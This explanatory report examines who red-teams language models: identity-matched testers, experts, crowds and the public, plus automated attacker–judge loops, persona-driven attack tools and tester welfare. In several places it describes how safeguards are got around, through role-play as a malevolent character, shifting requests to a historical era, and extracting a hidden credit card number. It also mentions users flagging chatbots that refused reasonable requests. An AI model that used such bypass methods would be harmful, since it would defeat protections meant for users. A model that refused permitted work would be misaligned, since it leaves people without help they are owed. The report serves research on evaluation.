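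*STAR* also found that the chatbot was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women, although it was not significantly more likely to do so about one race or one gender than another. Testers who examined race and gender separately could have missed this. However, each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Four races and two genders make eight combinations, and adding five age groups makes 40. With ten testers for each, the organiser would need 400 people and would still leave out religion, disability and class.

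The case for matching requires only that members of a group be more likely than others to recognise the harm, even if they don't all agree. The hate speech figures in *STAR* support a modest difference. Aroyo and colleagues describe demographic categories as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Organisers who can ask about the experience itself can often do without the proxy. Kim and colleagues did this by asking applicants to describe how the *jibangdae* stereotype had affected them, instead of accepting anyone who had attended the relevant kind of university.

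Experience is an imperfect guide too. Homan and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and colleagues in which more than 17,000 people rated social media posts. LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than others to call a post toxic, but people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to, perhaps because they had become used to it. An organiser could test what applicants notice by giving them sample conversations that contain known problems. The samples would have to come from several groups, or the organiser would only recruit people who notice the same things as whoever picked the samples.

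A group's experts can also overlook minorities within it, so a team that is diverse by nationality can leave out the same people as a less diverse team. Before Singapore's 2024 challenge, each country's experts voted for the three kinds of bias that concerned them most. None of the nine teams chose disability or sexual orientation, and neither became a main category for testing. Participants could still raise them under a heading for problems specific to their country, but few people do extra work on a subject their colleagues ranked as less important.

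### Does matching stereotype the testers?

Matching can reduce people to the trait that got them hired. A company might recruit a Black woman who is an excellent programmer and then ask her only about racism and sexism. The company would miss whatever she could have found in the model's code, and she might reasonably resent being limited this way. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues write that evaluations often leave out the communities an AI system affects, or include them only as a token. Matching brings those communities in but can make the tokenism worse.

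It can also mean that the most hurtful work goes to the people it hurts most. Kim's participants became more distressed as they collected insults about themselves. Ren and colleagues argue that red-teaming increasingly falls to members of marginalised groups. One woman they interviewed in China had managers who steered pornography testing towards women. A manager who believes that only members of a group can judge harm to it can use that belief to justify giving them all of that work.

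Organisers can reduce both risks by letting people choose. *STAR* let participants opt out of tasks, paid them at least the local living wage, and had outsiders make half of the attacks on each group. Outsiders were about as successful as insiders, so the results give organisers little reason to insist that people attack their own group. Organisers could ask outsiders to draw out hateful replies and ask willing insiders to judge a sample of them, which would expose the insiders to less abuse. Outsiders might miss the subtler attacks that Kim's participants devised, so some insiders may still want to write prompts themselves.

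Weidinger and colleagues also defend matching on moral grounds that don't depend on accuracy. They argue that the people a harm affects should have priority in judging it, because their judgment is more legitimate. On this view, a company should ask Muslims about anti-Muslim stereotypes even if Christians would flag the same replies. Experiments on who finds more can't settle this argument. But the argument supports giving affected people a say in the rules at least as much as it supports having them label transcripts, since annotators usually have to apply even the rules they think are wrong.

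### Missed facts or different values?

When an in-group annotator objects to a reply and an out-group annotator doesn't, the second person may have missed something, or may have understood the reply and judged it differently. A reader who has never heard of lynching won't see why the cheerful reply is disturbing, and would rate it safe. Another reader might know the history and still give the same rating, because they think the chatbot simply failed to understand the user and don't consider a clumsy reply unsafe.

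The reasons annotators gave in *STAR* include clear cases where knowledge was not the issue. One annotator thought a chatbot's statement that most Hispanics identify as Roman Catholic was questionable, but decided it was a fact and so not a stereotype. Someone else could accept the same fact and still think the chatbot should not have brought it up. Annotators also disagreed about whether a story that depicts racism promotes it, and whether the chatbot or the user was to blame when a user had tricked it into a bad reply. Some of these disputes came from unclear instructions, which a company can fix without recruiting anyone new.

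Raters can also disagree because of mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from careless rating and badly designed questions. The usual remedy is to remove unreliable raters, but an automatic filter could remove the only person in the group who understood a reference. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with the others as one warning sign of an unreliable rater, then checked each case by hand.

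Organisers could tell these explanations apart by asking people to rate a conversation twice. After the first rating, out-group annotators would read a short note from someone in the group explaining the reference. If they changed their minds, they had lacked a fact, and the organiser could add the note to the guidelines. If they understood the note and kept the same rating, the disagreement was probably about values. Some in-group annotators should also read an argument against objecting, since trying to persuade only one side would make that side look ignorant.

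A disagreement about values is still worth reporting to the developer. If 70% of Black users would find a reply unsafe and 36% of white users would, the company needs to know this before it releases the model, even if nobody has made a mistake. But recruiting more testers won't settle whether the model has failed the test. The company first has to decide how many people must object and whose objections should count for more.

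## Do experts, crowds and the public find different problems?

Even a large crowd can miss a whole subject. In 2022, nobody in Anthropic's crowd tried to make the model write harmful code, such as a program for knocking a website offline. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* suggests that inviting more specialists, or telling the crowd that such attacks would count, might have helped. Anthropic had kept its instructions loose to encourage creativity, and wasn't sure how much guidance to give.

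These remedies assume different causes. If one more sentence in the instructions would have produced the attacks, the crowd knew enough to carry them out but hadn't thought of them. Otherwise, Anthropic needed different testers. The data don't show which is true, because Anthropic tried only one set of instructions.

Anthropic's staff found a role-play attack that is missing from the crowd's data. It worked because training had made one model likely to help, even when asked to play a malevolent character. Finding the attack probably took familiarity with the model more than subject expertise. Crowdworkers had less chance to gain that familiarity because they didn't know which model they were talking to.

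The crowd did think of other attacks, but the results were hard to judge. A worker who knew no chemistry and asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine may have picked the more confident of the two replies as the more harmful. In another 916 attacks, workers sought personal information, and some of the addresses the assistant gave were invented. A worker who believed such an address was real would have reported a leak instead of a fabrication.

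The crowd also surprised Anthropic's researchers with a small group of attacks that sought misinformation in clever and subtle ways, and another about cruelty to animals. Reviewers who labelled the attacks by topic often had to use the tag "Other".

### What users complain about

Weidinger and colleagues compared their *STAR* conversations with those from Anthropic's crowd, the 2023 DEF CON event, and ordinary users who had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used software to place those with similar content close together on a map. An algorithm divided the map into 20 clusters. Two reviewers named each cluster, and a third helped settle the two names they disagreed on. The table shows five of the clusters.

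| Topic | Flagged by users | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON | *STAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 954 | 20 | 16 | 52 |
| Software and image analysis | 426 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Help with malicious acts | 13 | 797 | 35 | 39 |
| Account passwords and security | 83 | 9 | 476 | 10 |
| Gender and race bias | 65 | 140 | 45 | 1,013 |
| All 20 clusters | 3,165 | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 |

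The first two topics make up 44% of the conversations that users flagged, but less than 1% of those from the three red-teaming efforts. If the flagged conversations fairly represent what goes wrong in ordinary use, red-teamers barely tested the topics where nearly half of the problems occur.

But users flag more than safety failures. They might complain that a program didn't run or that the chatbot refused a reasonable request, and 347 of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about refusals and AI training. Anthropic had asked its crowd workers for offensive and harmful replies, so answers that were merely unhelpful fell outside their task.

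The map also can't separate the effect of who the testers were from other differences between the groups. Each group talked to different models, at different times between late 2021 and January 2024. *STAR* participants couldn't upload documents, and Anthropic's assistant handled only text, which helps explain why these two groups did so little image analysis. The samples from Anthropic and *STAR* include failed attacks, whereas users flagged only conversations that had gone wrong. Weidinger and colleagues add that differences in writing style may have affected where conversations appeared on the map, and other people might have named the clusters differently.

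The number of flags also depends on how often people ask about a subject. If 5% of 10,000 advice conversations go wrong, that produces 500 failures, while a 20% failure rate in 1,000 coding conversations produces 200. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that collects users' reports of how their conversations turned out, gives failure rates instead. Coding and debugging failed most often, at 32.0%, compared with 11.5% for planning and advice. The sample was small, but it suggests that advice may dominate the flags partly because people ask for it so often, and that the neglect of coding was the more serious gap.

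The topics of the red-teaming conversations largely followed the instructions. Participants in *STAR* were told to attack particular groups, and their conversations cluster around gender and race. A popular challenge at DEF CON involved a hidden credit card number, and many of the conversations there concern passwords and financial data. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage than specific ones.

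Their counts support this, but don't show that specific instructions spread people out more. The three largest clusters contain 52% of the conversations from Anthropic's crowd, which had the loosest instructions, and 56% of those from *STAR*. The figure was 43% at DEF CON, which set 21 challenges. *STAR*'s advantage was that its organisers had chosen where people would concentrate.

### Specialists and lay testers

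Medicine is a good field for studying the value of expertise, because a wrong answer can sound reasonable. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event where 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested ChatGPT on realistic clinical tasks. Medically trained reviewers judged 20.1% of 1,504 replies from four versions of the chatbot to be inappropriate, and about half of those contained false information.

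Many of the errors were subtle. In one case, the chatbot stated that a patient had never been pregnant, although the notes listed a C-section. In another, it missed an abbreviation in the notes for a treatment to prevent blood clots. A careful lay reader could have caught the first mistake, but few would have recognised the second.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar workshop with 46 people, 18 of whom had a clinical background. They worked for about two hours in 12 groups, each with at least one clinician, and reported 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful replies. The organisers had asked them to imagine well-meaning medical staff rather than attackers. In one conversation, GPT-4o suggested a knee replacement for a 79-year-old whose symptoms, according to the paper, pointed to sciatica or an inflamed bursa.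 In another, someone uploaded the same X-ray twice, labelled as before and after spinal surgery, and the model described a significant improvement.

Recognising the bad surgical advice takes medical training, but anyone can see that two identical pictures show no improvement. Balazadeh and colleagues reasonably argue that clinicians can identify flaws that developers would not. But they had no lay group for comparison, and Chang and colleagues put clinicians and technical people in the same teams, so neither event shows how many of the errors lay testers would have found.

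*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) offers the closest direct comparison of experts and crowdworkers, though on a different task, judging whether a reply supports someone who is having a hard time. In one dataset, crowdworkers thought 50% of conversations strongly conveyed an understanding of the person's feelings, while experts thought 20% did. In another, at least one crowdworker found the reply validating or understanding in 48% of the conversations where experts considered it dismissive. The 48% partly reflects the number of crowdworkers, since a larger group is more likely to include one generous rater. Still, if crowdworkers are as generous to chatbots, they may approve replies that a therapist would consider cold.

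Experts can help with this without reading every conversation. Microsoft's red team has studied how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how the team is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests. Guidelines could give other testers some of the specialists' knowledge, so expertise and instructions aren't always clearly separate.

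In biology and cybersecurity, researchers have compared people with different levels of skill, but to measure how much AI helps them rather than which flaws they find. In a 2026 study, Scale AI, a company that sells testing services to AI developers, gave non-experts biology tasks. Those using language models did better than a group with only the internet on nearly all tasks, and better than experts on several benchmarks. Nearly 90% said the models' safeguards did not meaningfully hinder them from getting information that could be misused.

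A developer therefore may not need a virologist to discover that its safeguards are weak, but it probably needs one to judge how dangerous the information is. Someone who does well on a benchmark with an AI's help might still not notice when the AI is wrong.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports weaker effects. With AI, novices' completion rate for the easiest attack was 18 percentage points higher, but most of the estimated benefits were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The models all dated from 2025, and stronger ones could produce different results. The study is a reason not to rely on novices alone for red-teaming, because when a novice fails to break into a system, the model may have given poor advice, or good advice that the novice couldn't use.

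Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend that cybersecurity experts judge whether what a model has built is dangerous. Working ransomware can lock up a hospital's records, which an explanation of ransomware cannot do, and many lay annotators could not tell whether a piece of code would work. The argument is sound, although all three work for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the demand for expert testers.

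Experts also miss problems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a review that found that AI red teams and traditional cybersecurity red teams work mostly apart, with separate researchers and conferences. If a company hires only one kind, its experts could all overlook the same stage of an attack.

### Results of public events

Supporters of public testing expect ordinary people to think of things that experts don't. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that they can reveal "off-label" uses, which the developer never intended, and failures in particular cultures or languages. It recommends combining public and expert testing. The conversations that users flagged make this plausible, although those people were using a chatbot for their own purposes rather than attending an organised event.

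In autumn 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a public exercise with NIST. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). Participants tried to make a TV guide reveal spoilers, a meal planner give harmful food advice, and a travel planner make things up. The spoilers were a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information.

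The exercise was part of a NIST pilot that tested applications in three ways. Red-teamers tried to break them, ordinary users tried to get useful answers, and testers ran a fixed list of prompts. NIST (2025) published example risk scores out of 10 for three applications, with higher scores meaning more risk. The scores can be compared only within a row of the table.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teamers | Ordinary users |
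|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

A different method scored highest for each application. Ordinary users seem to have exposed more risk than red-teamers in the TV guide, but this result depends on the questionnaires. Each score for people's sessions averages annotators' judgments with the testers' own answers, and the two groups answered different questions. On the annotators' judgments alone, the red-teamers' sessions scored slightly higher for all three applications (3.75 against 3.58 for the TV guide). The high risk score from users' own answers about the TV guide (5.00) still matters to its developer, because it may reflect problems that annotators didn't consider risky.

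The meal planner did worst on eight fixed prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including requests for a nut-free version and for meat as raw as possible. A few well-chosen questions can apparently reveal more problems than free conversation, at least in an application with one narrow purpose.

Humane Intelligence then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second event, at a security conference in October 2024. Two teams tested office software and other AI products from four developers, using six risk categories from a NIST framework. Choosing finalists by score is a sensible way to find skilled attackers, but it could undo part of the benefit of open enrolment, since a nurse who is bad at extracting TV spoilers might be very good at spotting unsafe medical advice.

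The Singapore challenge, which Humane Intelligence ran with IMDA, comes closer to comparing experts with the public. Both groups submitted AI replies they considered biased. Annotators accepted 60% of the submissions from the 54 invited experts and 61% of the 3,104 from the 308 online participants, so the public's reports were about as reliable as the experts'. On average, each expert had far more replies accepted, about 25 compared with six for each online participant.

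Even in this comparison, the groups differed in more than expertise. The experts met in person for organised sessions, while online participants could join at any time over 12 days, and two of the nine countries did not take part online. The experts had also helped choose the kinds of bias to test for. The acceptance rates measure how often annotators agreed with each group, but not whether the public found stereotypes the experts had missed.

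### The charge of "security theater"

In a 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might do useful red-teaming in private. But they argued that treating it as an answer to every possible risk came close to "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They thought this was especially true when nobody agreed on what a test should involve or what a company should publish afterwards.

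Companies can't easily refute the charge while they keep their results secret. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* acknowledges that most organisations have strong reasons not to share their findings, which can be offensive and embarrassing. It calls for common standards on how to test and what to release, and lists who should do the testing as an open question.

Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom come from the organisations behind the public events, agree that red-teaming is not a complete solution. They particularly blame in-house teams that are too uniform or too attached to the developer's own idea of harm, and lists of risks that are too general for any particular country or use. They present public exercises as a remedy for both. This answers the complaint about who takes part but not the one about results, because they don't report how many flaws were found or whether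 the developers fixed them.

Balazadeh and colleagues gave a more practical reply, publishing the harmful prompts and their answers to the 2024 review's list of questions for organisers. Two to four months after the workshop, they tried every prompt again on all four models. Many of the failures did not recur, in some cases even on the model that had produced them. The original findings could still be correct, since chatbots answer differently each time and companies update them, but the retest shows why a list of failures soon goes out of date. The groups also recorded only the failures, so nobody can calculate how often the models gave harmful advice.

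Majumdar and colleagues object more broadly that testers neglect how a model interacts with people and other systems. Better recruitment alone won't fix this, because a doctor testing a model in a chat window can judge its advice but not whether tired night-shift staff would follow it without checking.

The criticism that red-teaming is theatre seems fair when a company offers an exercise as proof that its product is safe. Testers may find few problems only because they looked in the wrong places, as Anthropic's crowd would have done if anyone had relied on it to test for harmful code. The criticism is much less fair to the medical workshops, whose organisers set out to find examples of failure, found them and published them.

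### Expertise, instructions and identity

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of instructions alone by using one AI model as the tester throughout. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's 2022 study, and rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The tester used these 45 versions to make 22,500 attacks on five models.

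The kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed an attack's odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as the choice of model under attack (1.31). If 17% of attacks normally succeed, these factors would raise the rate to about 20% and 21% respectively. Both changes are modest, but rewriting instructions costs an organiser almost nothing.

More detailed instructions sometimes made attacks less likely to succeed. On one well-guarded model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, compared with 5.3% when they asked for a way to make the poison ricin. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4%), but the examples came with particular sets of instructions, so something else about those sets could explain the difference.

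Feffer and colleagues used software as the attacker, and they present their simulations as a reason to study people, not as a substitute for studying them. A person might get bored with narrow instructions or ignore them. The researchers also counted successful attacks rather than distinct flaws, so the experiment can't show whether different wording leads testers to different problems.

The *STAR* map suggests that the instructions testers receive affect which problems they find. Bias and hatred towards particular groups account for 51% of the *STAR* conversations, compared with 15% for Anthropic's crowd and 7% for DEF CON. *STAR*'s testers were also more ethnically mixed than Anthropic's, but the share would have been high anyway because Google DeepMind had told them which groups to target.

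Instructions therefore probably have the most influence on which subjects people test. Expertise matters more when someone has to decide whether a plausible answer is wrong, as with the knee replacement. However, nobody has measured its effect by giving specialists and lay people the same red-teaming task. Identity has a smaller measured effect. In *STAR*, members of the targeted group were not significantly better at attacking the chatbot, but they flagged hate speech nine percentage points more often.

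That ranking could underestimate how much testers' identity matters, because neither *STAR* nor Anthropic's study could show whether members of a group are more likely to think of testing for harms to that group.

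## Can automated testing or better recruitment close the gaps?

Software can try thousands of prompts in an afternoon, and people need to read only a few of the replies. This makes it an obvious way to cover topics that testers avoid and tasks they find tedious, such as asking the same 300 questions in dialect and in standard English. It is less obviously useful for finding harms that nobody has thought of, because somebody still has to tell it what to look for.

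### How automated red-teaming works

A typical automated system uses two AI models to test a third. The attacker model receives a goal, such as getting the target to explain how to make a poison, and writes a prompt. The target replies, and a judge model scores the reply. If the score is low, the attacker rewrites the prompt and tries again. Feffer and colleagues needed a loop like this for their experiment on instructions because their attacker's first prompts didn't work. Their judge scored replies from 1 to 10, and they counted 6 or more as a successful attack.

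Most published research now concerns automated testing. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 were automated. Leading developers don't seem to publish what share of their testing they automate. OpenAI used AI models to write the prompts for one set of jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra, but it also mentioned difficult requests from human red-teamers.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that automates even the setup. An operator types goals in ordinary language, and an AI agent runs the attacks. When its developers tried it on Meta's Llama Scout model, the system made 7,727 attempts at 68 goals in about three hours, and about 85% of the attacks succeeded.

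That is about 114 attempts for each goal, far more than a person could make in the same time. The system also reported 232 critical findings, but many of these may be variations on the same weakness, since there were more than three per goal. Its operators still had to decide what to test. If they leave dialect off the list, the system is unlikely to find that a legal chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in dialect, however many attempts it makes.

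### Where people's choices remain

Many automated testing tools alter existing prompts, called seeds. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker data among four widely used red-teaming datasets. None of those crowdworkers tried to get harmful computer code, so a tool that started only from their conversations could still leave it untested.

Developers also choose the categories of harm. The system in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures its coverage by counting how many of six threat categories it has triggered. A perfect score means it found something in all six, but doesn't measure harms outside them. The system also scores each finding's novelty by its distance from the seeds and from known attack patterns. This discourages repetition, but the system could still score well for finding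 a new way to extract a password without ever testing questions about caste.

Testers must also choose how to judge whether a reply is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how 76 red-teaming papers made that decision. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging software. Human annotators judged replies in only 13 of the papers.

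### Do automated judges agree with people?

Wan and colleagues then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 replies, which two older Llama models had produced under attack. The lead author had read all the replies and labelled 48 as harmful. The table compares four of the judges with those labels.

| Judge | Harmful replies missed (of 48) | Other replies flagged (of 992) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
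| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

The first judge counts a reply as harmful if it contains no standard refusal phrase. The other three are models trained to classify text. The best of the eight was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model given written criteria and a yes-or-no question. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.81, on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI Moderation scored 0.21.

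Some of the disagreements were mistakes. OpenAI Moderation checked only the reply, not the request, and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Other disagreements arose because it has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for things like fake news. A developer that relied on it would still have this gap however many prompts it ran.

The choice of judge could change which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier flagged more harmful replies from Llama 2, while OpenAI Moderation flagged more from Llama 3. The human labels showed hardly any difference between the two models.

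However, the human labels were one person's judgments. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history. A judge that agrees with the person who labelled the data may therefore have the same gaps in knowledge. A developer would have to compare its labels with those of South Korean annotators to find out whether it would detect a stereotype about people from Chungcheong. Newer models would probably make fewer plain mistakes, but someone would still have to decide what counts as harm.

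### Do people or programs find more?

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 puzzles on the website Crucible. In a typical puzzle, the user tries to get a language model to reveal protected information. People who used automation on a puzzle eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked entirely by hand.

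This probably overstates the benefit of automation. The researchers had to infer from people's behaviour who had used it. They first labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who gave up after five tries would therefore count as a failure of manual testing, while the sessions of people who kept trying were more likely to count as automated. People who can write an attack program may also be better at the puzzles anyway.

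In 187 of the 347 cases that involved automation, the person had also worked by hand, perhaps to find an approach worth automating. On some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who succeeded with automation. Mulla and colleagues work for the company that runs Crucible, and every puzzle had a solution that software could check. Their results are good evidence that automation helps to extract secrets, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps to find demeaning stereotypes.

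*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two general reasons why such comparisons mislead. Open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average. Programs can also make far more attempts, so they may find more flaws per hour even if a smaller share of their attempts succeed.

*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) avoids some of these problems by comparing methods of attack instead of attackers. The system succeeded 75% of the time using only methods developed by people, 78% using only methods it had devised itself, and 82% using both (86% in the paper's text). This shows that software can devise effective methods. But a success rate doesn't show which harms those methods uncovered, and none of these studies compares how serious the problems found by people and by software were.

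*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) still describes manual testing as critical for discovering new kinds of attack. It also quotes Anthropic's view that red-teaming can be a "precursor" to automated tests. This seems a sensible way to divide the work, because once a person has noticed and described a new problem, software can check for it in every later version of the model.

### Giving the attacker a persona

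Automated tools usually vary the kind of harm and the style of attack, but not who seems to be asking. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had the attacker model write as one of four invented characters, two expert red-teamers and two ordinary users. In other runs, a model generated new characters to suit each prompt. The table gives average results across six target models. The variety score is higher when the prompts have fewer words in common.

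| Character | Successful attacks | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The expert personas made attacks more successful, while the generated user personas mainly made them more varied. But the historical revisionist persona did well because the attacker moved its requests to an earlier era, which gets around safeguards without any historical expertise. More varied prompts also don't necessarily find more flaws, because prompts with few words in common can expose the same one. The experiment shows that personas can improve an automated tool, but it doesn't show that a simulated yoga instructor finds the same problems as a real one.

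Deng and colleagues also asked 11 people who evaluate AI systems for a living to write their own personas. One thought most of the resulting prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. The participants broadly agreed that the tool should not replace human red-teamers, though some would use it when none were available.

Participants found the tool more useful as a source of ideas. One participant wrote a persona for a product designer, and the tool turned it into someone who resented spending time on accessibility and wanted a speech that undermined disabled people's needs. The attack worked, and the participant had not expected it. People who edited the tool's prompts more tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas tended to succeed less often. With only 11 participants, this is weak evidence that the human work after the first draft matters.

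### Have better models won over red-teamers?

In a 2025 study by Ren and colleagues, 11 of 15 red-teamers interviewed in China had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, describing them as inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. One red-teamer did use ChatGPT to turn a few convincing pieces of misinformation into many variants, and the whole team adopted the method.

The complaint that automated testing is weak is probably out of date for many tasks. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment, a frontier model wrote stronger attacks than the smaller model they mainly used, and agents can now run a whole test without anyone writing code. But nobody seems to have repeated the interviews, so it isn't clear how many red-teamers have changed their minds.

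The complaint about unsuitable tools may be harder to address. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that experts in each field have to supply the first examples and principles, because a tool has nothing to build on in a new area. Today's models can draw on much more information about most fields, so they may need fewer examples. A hospital would still want a doctor to check whether the examples resemble mistakes that could hurt a patient.

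### Randomised instructions

Organisers can also direct human testers more systematically. For their *STAR* study, Weidinger and colleagues used software to assemble different instructions for each conversation. The instructions gave testers a rule to break, sometimes a group to target, and a randomly chosen level of aggression and type of use to imitate, such as searching for information. Testers picked their own topic but had to commit to it before they started.

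This stops people from concentrating on familiar or easy subjects. It also lets the organisers work out which instructions made a failure more likely, without running a separate test for each. Suppose they collect 8,400 conversations and vary ten rules, three levels of aggression, five uses and eight groups. Each group appears in 1,050 conversations, which is plenty for comparing groups. But each of the 1,200 possible combinations appears in only seven, so the organisers would learn little about any particular combination.

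Every extra instruction also gives testers more to keep in mind. Partly for this reason, Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five and left out more complex identities, such as those that combine race and gender with age or disability. They also warn that tight instructions can prevent experts from using their expertise. A doctor who suspects that a chatbot overlooks dangerous drug combinations can't test this if she is told to try to make it insult women.

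Weidinger and colleagues suggest that experts treat the instructions as a starting point. Organisers could also set aside part of each session for free exploration and compare its findings with those from the assigned part. Free exploration is valuable because random assignment, like automated testing, covers only the options somebody has listed. For example, a tester in India might well think of caste when the organisers had not.

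### Recruiting for missing knowledge

After a first round of tests, organisers can check which languages, topics and kinds of user received few attempts, then recruit people who know about them. Even a few recruits can help if the company combines their knowledge with automation. For example, a Khmer speaker could spend a week writing 50 examples and checking the automated judge's decisions on a few hundred replies. Software could then run thousands of variations on those examples, and the speaker could review the cases where the judge was unsure.

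Writing those examples took relevant knowledge, and the speaker could not have run all the variations alone. The method would still miss anything the speaker considered normal, so using two or three speakers from different backgrounds would be safer.

Pay affects whether recruits use what they know. Weidinger and colleagues paid participants for their time to remove the incentive to rush. Paying for time costs more per conversation than piecework if people take longer, and organisers still have to check the quality of the work.

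Recruiting people for their experience of prejudice also places a burden on them. Kim and colleagues warn that putting technical efficiency before participants' welfare can increase the imbalance of power between those who design AI systems and those who evaluate them. A company might reduce this problem by giving these recruits a say in what it tests and how it defines harm, as well as paying them for transcripts.

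Reporting channels open to outsiders can collect reports from anyone who encounters a problem, including people no recruiter would think of, such as the small-town student whose chatbot knows nothing about the town. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard flaw reports and a system for passing them to every developer affected, which would help when several models share a flaw. But most users see a system only after its release, and they can report only what they recognise as wrong.

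### Publishing who tested what

Better reporting would help outsiders see which of these remedies a company had used. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without the instructions that produced it. If publishing the exact instructions could help attackers, a company can instead describe their main features, such as their length, the risks they named and whether they included examples. Wan and colleagues add that researchers should state their definition of harm, the version and settings of the judge, and the relevant expertise of any human annotators.

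Neither proposal is mainly about who the testers were. A fuller standard could combine them with a short statement of:

- the number of testers, the hours they worked and the share done by the most active
- the hours spent on each major topic and in each language
- testers' relevant expertise and background, in groups large enough to protect their privacy
- the number of people who declined or left each topic

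Reporting hours matters because a company could otherwise advertise testers from 30 countries who had each spent 20 minutes writing in English. Some of the details could show attackers where testing was limited, so a company might give the full report to an auditor or regulator and publish a summary. Such a report would let a reader in Cambodia see that nobody had tested the product in Khmer, which published system cards rarely make possible, but producing it would not uncover flaws.

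### Welfare measures that researchers have tested

The few trials of ways to protect people from disturbing material have mostly involved content moderation. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) altered the images that working reviewers saw at Google. Showing the images in greyscale reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) had more success with blurring in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, where crowdworkers could reveal parts of an image when they needed to. Some of their designs reduced the emotional impact without making people slower or less accurate.

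Both studies measured how people felt around the time of the task, so they can't show whether greyscale or blurring prevents depression or PTSD. The techniques also have limited use in red-teaming. They might help someone who tests an image generator, but a red-teamer who asked for a picture of a severed head already knows what the blurred image shows.

Softening text has had mixed results. *HateBuffer* (2025) compared a control group with people who used three versions of a tool for reviewing hateful comments. The tool could hide the group under attack, reword offensive language and let users reveal the original. Users rated the comments as less hateful and were no less accurate. They didn't feel better or less tired than the control group, though they said in interviews that the tool had protected them. People's opinions of a welfare measure may therefore differ from its measured effect.

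The evidence on counselling comes mainly from surveys. Pendse and colleagues cite one in which moderators had less distress if they talked to colleagues or had mental health services available, but using those services was not significantly linked to lower distress. People who feel worst have the most reason to seek counselling, so this result doesn't show that counselling fails. Moderators in other studies avoided counsellors because they feared traumatising them or thought the counsellor would report back to their employer. Making counsellors independent of the employer might ease the second fear.

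There don't seem to be good trials of rotation, in which people regularly switch away from disturbing topics. Rotation could reduce each person's exposure, but it exposes more people to the material and interrupts people who are building expertise. Gauthier and colleagues call for trials of changes to the pace of work and to how moderators see and hear material. They suggest extending such protections to red-teamers.

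### Practices borrowed from other jobs

Pendse and colleagues take ideas from other occupations. Some actors use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character after a performance, and talk to colleagues about how the part made them feel. A red-teamer could similarly use a separate username and chat application for testing, and think of the malicious user as somebody else.

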